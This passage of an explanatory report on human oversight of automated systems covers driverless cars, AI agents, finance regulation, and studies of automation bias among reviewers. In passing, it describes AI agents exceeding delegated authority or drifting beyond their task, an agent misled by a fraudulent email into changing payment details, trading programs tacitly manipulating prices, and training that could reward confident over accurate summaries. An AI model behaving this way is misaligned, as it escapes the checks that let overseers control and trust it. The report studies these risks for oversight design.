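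The DMV saw a pattern, and its spokesperson told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026) that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective measures. The two descriptions are compatible, because a fault can be rare per trip and still recur whenever cars meet the same kind of closure. The DMV's concern seems more important here, because construction workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed and have not chosen to take part in a test of its software.

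Waymo could change nearly 4,000 cars with one update and take them all off freeways in a day, whereas a fine or ban for a human who drives through a row of cones affects only that driver. But cars that run the same software also share its faults, which may be why three of them entered the same closure. Neither the company nor the regulator could be sure the summer's repair had worked until the cars encountered real roadworks again.

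A human in the loop might not have done better, since nobody could approve every lane change. A narrower rule might help, such as requiring a car to get a remote assistant's confirmation before it passes anything that resembles a closure. Remote assistants would then make a few decisions an hour across the fleet, or perhaps a few hundred. The rule would still depend on the car detecting the cones.

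The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The DMV has given no end date, and freeway service was still suspended on 20 November (Anderson, 2026, *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*).

### When regulators accept full automation

Regulators can stop requiring human approval more easily for driverless cars than for hiring or lending, partly because they can see the results. A crash happens in public and leaves damage, police records and sensor data. When a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The freeway ban suggests that regulators need to measure near misses as well as injuries, or they will learn about some hazards only after someone is killed.

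Regulators can also compare driverless cars with human drivers, whose safety record is poor enough that keeping a human driver leads to avoidable deaths. Most employers couldn't say how often their recruiters reject the best candidate, so they have no comparable baseline for a CV tool.

Driving is also repetitive enough to make the comparison meaningful. Utah's prescription pilot is still too small to reveal rare harms, whereas Waymo's cars cover millions of miles a week on similar streets. Evidence from city streets can't show that a car is safe on a freeway, which is why permits are limited.

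Finally, one company is responsible for the whole system. In hiring, the software company and the employer can each blame the other for wrongly rejecting an applicant. A driverless-car company in California holds the permit, proves that it can pay for injuries, receives the police notices and loses access to the road if the software fails. California leaves much of this responsibility with the company even if it sells the car to a private owner. For example, the company must keep the automated system off public roads until the car has installed every available safety update.

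## AI agents and automated finance

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself, such as searching files, running code, sending emails or making payments. Many agents ask for the user's permission before some of these actions, which puts the user in the loop. Like a driverless car, an agent can act faster than a person can approve, but unlike the car, it can usually wait safely for an answer. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how much the delay matters and how good the user's answers are.

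### The arithmetic of approving every action

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to process suppliers' invoices. The agent opens emails, matches invoices to orders, updates the accounts and makes payments. If it takes 400 actions an hour and a bookkeeper needs 30 seconds to review each one, the bookkeeper would need 200 minutes to review every hour of the agent's work.

The wholesaler would need four bookkeepers to keep up with the agent. With only one, the agent could take 120 actions an hour and would spend 70% of its time waiting. To keep pace alone, that bookkeeper could spend only nine seconds on each action.

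Hiring more bookkeepers would not fully solve the problem, because a mistake can span several actions. Suppose a fraudster emails the wholesaler, posing as a regular supplier with new bank details. The agent updates the supplier's record and, 60 actions later, proposes to pay a genuine invoice for £4,800. The invoice matches the order, so a bookkeeper who looks only at the payment has no reason to refuse it. The earlier change to the record looked like routine administration, and a different bookkeeper may have approved it.

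### Approval fatigue and lost skill

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who supervise agents also get worse at it over time.

They first argue that the user has two jobs. The bookkeeper wants to get the invoices paid by Friday, but is also supposed to stop the agent from paying the wrong ones. Doing that well would require following the agent's plan, remembering what it has already done and foreseeing what each action might cause. Agents generate this information faster than anyone can properly read it. After approving many prompts, users stop paying close attention, which engineers call approval fatigue.

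Meanwhile, the bookkeeper gets less practice at matching invoices and may lose some of the skill needed to spot a bad match. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because a more capable system leaves its operator less prepared for the rare occasions when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users quickly approve any plan with a confident summary, and developers count those approvals as successes, training could favour confident summaries over accurate ones.

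The paper is a review and an argument, with no new experiment. Its most relevant evidence is that experienced programmers who supervised coding agents tended to assume that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some of the other evidence is less direct, such as an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from supervising an agent. The evidence that supervisors take shortcuts therefore seems stronger than the evidence that supervising an agent causes a lasting loss of skill.

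One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a longer plan. They partly agree with a second objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but note that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long shift. They also doubt that agents will soon be aligned well enough with people's intentions to need no watching.

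Their proposed remedies include breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. They also suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the related actions together. At the wholesaler, a bookkeeper who saw the new bank details beside the £4,800 payment would have a reason to phone the supplier. Employers could also measure whether review times are falling while approval rates stay the same, but they acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance.

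### What users do with permission prompts

Anthropic reported in a 2026 engineering post that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. The high rate could reflect approval fatigue, or most of the actions may have deserved approval. Telling the difference would require knowing how often users approved harmful actions. The same ambiguity arises when a bank's officers nearly always agree with a credit score.

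An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many people therefore seem to move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience, rather than stop supervising. But experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which could explain some of the interruptions.

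### Does the saved time come from weaker review?

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make a more basic objection to human review. They write about general-purpose AI in policing, meaning systems built on large language models that can attempt almost any task described in words. Police forces hope these systems will save officers time by summarising evidence and drafting reports, and that officers will keep the results safe by checking them. Relins and Birks think the police cannot have both the time savings and the safety, because to find an error in an analysis, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. They conclude that the promised automation is possible "only to the extent that human oversight is relaxed".

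Suppose a detective needs two hours to read an interview transcript and half an hour to write a summary. If an AI system writes the summary in a minute but the detective still reads the whole transcript to check it, the system saves less than half an hour of the two and a half hours. The detective could instead check each sentence of the summary against the page it cites, which might take twenty minutes. That would catch an invented statement but miss an alibi that the summary left out.

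The claim is largely right for omissions, because finding what a summary leaves out usually means going back to the source, even though checking what it includes can be quick. British employers face the same trade-off with CV tools.

The claim is too strong for some other tasks. An officer who attended a burglary already knows what happened, and might check a draft report in five minutes instead of spending half an hour writing one. Relins and Birks say the system's contribution is redundant if reviewers already know the right analysis, but here it saves the officer 25 minutes. Similarly, if software finds a meeting place in 10,000 messages, an officer can confirm it by reading one message. These systems save time whenever an answer is easier to check than to produce. Even then, a quick check may be inadequate. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which code that passed automated tests was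 often still unfit for use.

Relaxing review might also be acceptable if the system makes fewer mistakes than the officers it replaces. Waymo's crash record provides this kind of comparison for driving on city streets. Relins and Birks argue that there is no agreed way to measure the accuracy of open-ended summaries and analyses. They therefore want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have evaluated it on specific policing tasks.

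### Financial supervisors look at the whole process

In February 2026, financial industry participants told the Bank of England that the human-in-the-loop model was breaking down as firms moved generative AI and agents into core processes (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*). A global survey summarised in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* also concluded that "traditional manual oversight" does not suit the technology.

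In May, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the entire process that uses the technology, as they would have done before adopting it, according to Risk.net's article *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*.

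Suppose a bank uses AI to write memos about businesses that want loans, and the memos often leave out existing overdrafts. A credit officer who reads one memo at a time sees nothing wrong. If a senior manager is accountable for the whole process, they have good reason to have staff compare a sample of memos with the full files, which would reveal the pattern. The manager would also have to decide which model to use, when to stop using it and how many errors to tolerate.

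This approach is better at finding recurring faults, but it does less for a borrower whose own memo nobody checked. Data protection law also still applies, so an EU bank with an excellent process could breach Article 22 of the GDPR by letting software alone refuse a personal loan, unless an exception applied. Financial supervisors are mainly concerned with whether firms and markets are sound, while Article 22 protects the individual applicant, so it is unsurprising that the two emphasise different controls.

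The FSB's June 2026 consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, still lists human approval of every decision as an option where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. Other options include having a person step in when the system's confidence in its output is low, a "kill switch" that halts the system, and letting customers appeal. The practices are not binding, and firms can choose among them.

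The FSB also suggests that firms investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. It accepts that machines may do most of the monitoring, as long as the firm and its staff keep "ultimate accountability". The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) show that an industry workshop in the same month included a human in the loop among the safeguards in a case study on generative AI, alongside adversarial testing and auditable records.

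### How much UK finance automates

In 2024, 55% of AI uses in British financial firms involved automated decisions, but only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). About a quarter of the uses with automated decisions were semi-autonomous, meaning that the systems could make a range of decisions alone but people were meant to handle critical or ambiguous ones.

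In October 2026 the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, published a new survey with detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the answers from the 105 firms that completed it in full. Firms could report more than one kind of use.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
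| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

The 2% in this table is a share of firms, about two of them, whereas the 2% in the 2024 survey was a share of AI uses, so the two figures do not show that autonomy has stayed the same. The 46% figure is more informative, because twice as many firms relied on rules set in advance as on human approval for particular actions. Baum and Laux would call such rules anticipatory oversight, since people decide beforehand what the agent may do.

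Firms are more cautious about sensitive actions. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even including plans for the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades alone, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report on a Financial Times article.

These figures rely on firms' own descriptions, and a bank could mistake an agent's decisions for "decision support", as many British employers did with their hiring tools. Firms may also know little about the AI systems they buy. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% said they understood these systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances.

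### When many agents trade at once

High-frequency trading systems already place orders in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one, so firms rely on limits and on being able to stop the system. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. In July 2026 the Bank of England was exploring kill switches for AI trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

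Agents at different firms could also cause harm together. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered in November what might happen if many agents respond to similar information, and that the Bank warned they could amplify market swings and shortages of ready cash. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by Wharton business school researchers in which trading programs manipulated prices without communicating, by responding repeatedly to each other's trades.

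Having a person approve each trade might not prevent AI agents from all selling at once. If agents at ten banks propose selling the same bond after the same piece of news, each bank's reviewer sees one sensible sale. Human approval would slow the selling, which could help, but only someone with a view of the whole market could see that all the banks were selling. Kill switches are also risky, because the market might lose many of its buyers if every firm used one at the same moment.

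### Approval only for costly or irreversible actions

A middle course is to require human approval for actions that are high-stakes or hard to undo, and to control the rest with limits and logs. Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, takes this approach. It advises organisations to restrict in advance which tools and data an agent can use, and to require human approval at defined checkpoints, such as before the agent permanently deletes data or makes a payment. It also recommends monitoring agents after deployment and regularly checking that human oversight still works.

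The wholesaler could require approval for large payments, deletions and changes to bank details. If these make up 20 of the 400 actions each hour, a bookkeeper reviewing them full-time has three minutes for each instead of nine seconds, which is enough time to phone a supplier whose bank details have changed.

Deciding what belongs on the list is the difficult part. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, would let an agent take reversible actions alone within a budget, but would have a person review irreversible ones first. They add that reversibility depends on an action's effects in the world as well as in the database, since "an e-mail recalled is still read". The wholesaler can change a supplier's bank details back in seconds, but may never recover a payment sent to the fraudster.

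Approval thresholds also leave gaps. The FSB suggests human approval, or authorisation by two people, for transactions above a certain value. If the wholesaler sets this value at £1,000, an agent could still make ten wrong payments of £900. A limit on total spending per day or per supplier would catch many such cases. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend applying limits to all of an organisation's agents together, because each agent could stay within its own budget while their combined spending was far too high.

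Logs help people find out what went wrong and change the rules. They are most useful if they record where an instruction came from. A log showing that the new bank details came from an incoming email rather than the wholesaler's staff could trigger a check before the next payment. If nobody reads the log until the end of the month, it will be too late to prevent the loss, though the log will still explain it.

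Limits are especially important when agents delegate to other agents. Darapaneni and colleagues assume an 8% chance at each handoff that an agent requests more authority than the previous agent had. If nothing blocks these requests, the chance that the final action exceeds the original authority after eight handoffs is 1 − 0.92⁸, or about 49%. If each handoff blocks 95% of excessive requests, and a check on the final action stops 90% of those that remain, the chance falls to about 0.3%.

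These percentages are assumptions chosen for illustration. The model also includes a separate 34% chance that, over eight handoffs, the agents drift from the original goal without exceeding their authority, which permission checks cannot prevent. For example, the wholesaler might ask for a list of overdue invoices to discuss with suppliers, and the last agent, which has permission to send emails, might email the suppliers about them.

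Relins and Birks also point out that the stakes of a task can change after the AI has finished it. A summary of a police incident may seem like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether someone needs protection. Many small uses can also have a large combined effect. An organisation that reviews only "high-stakes" actions therefore has to consider who will later rely on the output. It also has to check a sample of the low-stakes work in case it has misjudged the stakes.

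Selective approval still seems the most workable of these arrangements for an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour. The alternatives are to pay for several reviewers per agent, to accept reviews that last a few seconds, or to risk irreversible mistakes by letting the agent act without review.

### British regulators ask for evidence

The FCA does not plan to write rules specifically for AI and expects firms to manage it under existing ones, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The FCA's *Mills Review* observed that firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. It warned, in a passage quoted by CIO Dive, that risks will shift from harm within one firm towards "system-wide harms". In November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

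The ICO opened a call for evidence on agents on 8 October and closed it on 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the call covers six themes, including data security, accountability and automated decision-making. For each theme, the ICO describes the challenge, sets out what it expects and asks how organisations deal with the challenge in practice. The document creates no binding rules, but the responses will inform the ICO's statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

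Agents make the ICO's test of meaningful human involvement harder to apply. Suppose a bank's agent gathers a loan applicant's records, works out their income, compares it with the bank's lending criteria and drafts a refusal. An officer who approves only the last step has the power to change the outcome, which is one of the ICO's draft criteria. But if the agent missed a second salary, the officer would have to check the payslips to consider the relevant facts. Under selective approval, the code would need to specify how much of the agent's earlier work a reviewer must examine at a checkpoint.

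## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

A reviewer makes an AI system's decisions more accurate only if they correct more errors than they add. Suppose the machine is wrong in a share *p* of cases. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *d* of those errors, but wrongly overturns a share *f* of the machine's correct outputs. The final error rate is then:

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The first term is the errors that get past the reviewer, and the second is the errors that the reviewer adds.

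Suppose a bank's software recommends 1,000 loan decisions and gets 20% of them wrong. A credit officer who corrects 40% of errors (*d* = 0.4) and overturns 3% of correct recommendations (*f* = 0.03) will fix 80 of the 200 errors and miss 120. The officer will also overturn 24 of the 800 correct recommendations, so 144 decisions, or 14.4%, end up wrong. If the bank buys better software that gets only 5% wrong, the same officer corrects 20 errors but adds about 28, so the review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%.

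Review stops helping when the errors corrected, *pd*, equal the errors added, (1 − *p*)*f*, which happens at *p* = *f*/(*d* + *f*), or about 7% for this officer. If the officer overturned recommendations at random, *d* would equal *f* and the break-even would be 50%, so review would add more errors than it corrected whenever the software was right more than half the time. An officer who signs everything neither corrects nor adds errors, and Cigna's doctors must have come close to that at 1.2 seconds a claim.

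The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but they often aren't. If each machine error does ten times as much harm as each error the reviewer adds, review reduces total harm whenever the machine's error rate is above *f*/(10*d* + *f*), or about 0.7%. This is one reason to have clinicians review an insurer's refusals even if the software is fairly accurate.

### Why a better machine changes the reviewer

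This arithmetic assumes that *d* and *f* stay fixed as the machine improves, which is unlikely. People miss more of what they are looking for when it becomes rarer, as Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, said of cancer screening in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). A better machine may also make subtler mistakes. If *d* fell to 0.2 while *f* stayed at 0.03, the break-even would rise to 13%. But an officer who trusted the new software more might also overturn fewer correct recommendations. If *f* fell to 0.005 as well, the break-even would be about 2.4%. The bank would therefore have to measure its officers again to learn whether review still helps, because the software's accuracy alone isn't enough to tell.

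In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. If every objection had changed the result, the break-even would be about 18.5%, well above the officer's 7%. But the experts rarely revised their own ratings, even when they had recognised that the AI's output was poor.

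### Radiologists who followed wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from a purported AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

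With these figures, the formula gives a poor result for review. At the test's error rate of 30%, the very experienced radiologists would be wrong about 29% of the time, barely better than the fake AI. The inexperienced ones would be wrong about 38% of the time and would do better to copy it. However, a rating can be one step off without changing a patient's care. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that real systems make far fewer errors and that nobody's health depended on these readings. The experiment also compared good advice only with bad advice, so it can't show how many of the difficult images the radiologists would have got right without any advice.

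*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared readers' performance with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and reread them six weeks later with a commercial AI system. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. For healthy patients whom the AI wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

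The readers could inspect an area the AI had flagged and dismiss it, but when the AI missed a cancer, they had no flagged area to check. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at those images slightly less intently. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers want developers to focus on reducing missed cancers. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately made nearly half of the AI's outputs wrong. Still, the pattern is worrying for a tool like the retailer's CV screener, which shows an empty work history where it should show ten years of employment.

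False alarms can also mislead people, especially beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which the AI had marked harmless features as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable 63% of the time without AI and 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time both with and without AI. Experience seems to help, but it did not fully protect experienced readers in the two mammography studies.

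The problem also arises with human advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI system.

### Reviewers who overruled good advice

People also reject correct advice from machines, which raises *f*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants made an identification before seeing any advice. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice.

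In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their answer to agree with the AI only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, so the advice did slightly more harm than good when it changed their minds.

The largest study of overseers in hiring and lending, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, comes from the European Commission's research centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, and the researchers paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Some decided alone, while others received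 recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed both systems equally. Those who decided without AI tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this bias but did not remove bias based on nationality. The generic AI reversed the gender bias, so that participants disfavoured women, and also led them to discriminate against Italians.

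Yet neither system had much influence. Even when the AI clearly recommended one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants gave the advice little weight, and they gave bad advice as much weight as good. In follow-up interviews, some professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. An employer that wants its overseers to prevent discrimination would at least need to tell them to do so.

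### People and AI together

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. To combine results from different tasks, they measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts, people with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

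Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the combinations showed losses in decision tasks but gains in creative ones, and no overall loss in studies from 2022 and 2023. A larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), suggests that this improvement did not last. It finds a similar benefit from adding AI across 1,955 comparisons with people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

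The second comparison matters more for a rule that adds a human reviewer to a machine. It is a demanding test because an organisation may not know beforehand whether its staff or its software will do better. Results varied greatly between studies, and in many experiments people used AI as an assistant rather than checking its decisions. But the pattern matches the break-even formula, which requires a more discerning reviewer as the machine improves.

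Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers did not measure why the doctors gained so little from it.

Sweden's MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, is the best evidence that people and AI can work well together. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists in the usual way. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, so the lighter workload does not seem to have led to more missed cancers. The trial does not show how much the radiologists improved on the AI's readings,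 because it had no group in which AI read the images alone.

Other evidence suggests that reviewers do catch AI errors. The Parliament Magazine mentions British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. Three experts graded 280 research runs without knowing which set-up had produced each one. If the supervising researcher found a design flaw and refused to approve the study, the run counted as a success. This is a sensible way to measure *d*, but it doesn't penalise a supervisor who also blocks sound studies.

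### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer's *d* might also fall because they no longer practise the task themselves. The main evidence comes from four Polish endoscopy centres, where doctors began using AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies without AI. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still did without AI.

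The Polish study compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone, so different patients or seasonal changes could explain part of the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used such a system. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, this last rate was no better than the original one.

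The Norwegian study found no lasting gain or loss of skill, which makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller one. The AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, who may never have come to rely on it. Together, the two studies don't establish that using AI causes loss of skill, but they make it reasonable for hospitals to monitor for it. Neither study lasted long enough to test the effect of spending years approving a machine's work.

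### Green's case against oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills and official guides on government use of algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. The others emphasised officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm or required meaningful human input. Green argued that nearly all these policies relied on people to oversee algorithms effectively, although most research suggested that people could not.

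Green argues that ineffective oversight is worse than useless because it legitimises faulty systems. Suppose a council wants software that gets a fifth of housing support decisions wrong. Residents would probably object if the software decided alone. If an official signs each decision, the council can present the software as a tool that merely assists staff. But if the official is as good as the credit officer, 14.4% of the decisions will still be wrong, and the council and its supplier can blame the official. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing.

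Green would allow governments to use algorithms, but not to let them decide alone. He proposes that an agency first explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and provide evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer. The agency would then publish its case and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

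The history of one hospital AI system supports checking first. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, Sánchez reports, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had been reviewing its alerts, but each saw one patient at a time and could not have calculated those rates.

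Green's proposal has drawbacks. Public approval would be slow, and some evidence about oversight can come only from real use. Officials who decide without software also make mistakes, so an agency should compare the reviewed system with its existing process rather than with perfection. Green wrote only about governments, and it is unclear who would give public approval for a bank's software. The requirement for evidence seems easier to defend than the one for public approval, since an organisation that relies on human review as a safeguard ought to have some evidence that it works.

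Defenders of human review can reply that the reviewers in many experiments worked under poor conditions, which organisations could improve. The evidence for this varies a good deal between measures.

### Letting the reviewer question the system

One improvement is to let the reviewer do more than accept or reject. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* explains why this helps by using the oracle machine, an imaginary computer from the theory of computation that can pause, put a question to an outside source and use the answer. Here the outside source is the reviewer. A question counts as a "real query" only if the answer could lead the machine to different outputs, and stopping the machine doesn't count as an output.

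In what the paper calls trivial monitoring, the machine sends the person no real queries, and the person can stop it but can't change its answer. In an endpoint action, the machine sends one real query at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output. In an involved interaction, the machine sends more than one real query, the number need not be limited, and it can continue computing after each answer. Mathematicians call the second arrangement a many-one reduction and the third a Turing reduction. With the same person answering, an involved interaction can solve every problem that an endpoint action can, as well as others.

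Suppose the credit officer can read a payslip but can't do the bank's affordability calculation, and the software has wrongly refused an applicant because it counted only one of their two salaries. If the officer can only accept or block the output, they can stop the refusal but can't get a correct answer from the software. If the officer makes the final decision, they have to do the calculation themselves or guess. If they can ask which salaries the software counted and tell it to add the second, it can recalculate correctly. An officer therefore needs more skill to reach the right answer by making the final decision than by correcting the software's inputs.

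This argument covers the errors a person could fix and doesn't show how many people fix in practice. Each extra question takes time and gives a tired reviewer another chance to make a mistake. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* also acknowledges that more questions make the process harder to predict. The advantage is smaller for a yes-or-no decision, because someone who knows "no" is wrong also knows the right answer. It should be larger for a treatment plan or a long report, which can be wrong in many ways.

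### Better interfaces

A randomised trial with a recent model suggests that showing reviewers information about the AI's accuracy can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points for the true benefit.

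Three other language models produced the traffic light, so part of the improvement came from machines checking machines. Those models may also detect errors planted by researchers more easily than a mistake they would all make themselves. If they all made the same mistake, the light might be green and the doctor would get no warning.

A simpler measure is to make corrections easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. An interface that lets a recruiter approve a rejection with one click but requires a written justification to restore an applicant will therefore probably lower *d*, even if the justification is only meant for record-keeping.

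Explanations of AI recommendations have a mixed record in helping reviewers catch errors. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the experiments from the 2024 meta-analysis and concluded that people and AI might do better together if people received explanations and later learned whether each decision had been right. But The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase a doctor's trust without helping them tell right from wrong. Feedback on outcomes looks more promising, though recruiters rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

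### Training and time

General training in AI does not seem to be enough for reviewers to catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about twice as large.

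The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. The American cadets' low rate of automation bias could reflect their training, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways, and they were still reluctant to accept correct advice. Training in the faults of one system, such as a CV tool's trouble with unusual layouts, might work better than a general course, but these trials did not test that.

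More time should help reviewers if they use it to look at the evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial briefs against company accounts. It caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, 48% with three lines and 100% with nine. By the paper's calculation, if nine lookups take 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, the full check saves time overall once more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. The experiment did not involve people, who get tired and may use extra time less effectively.

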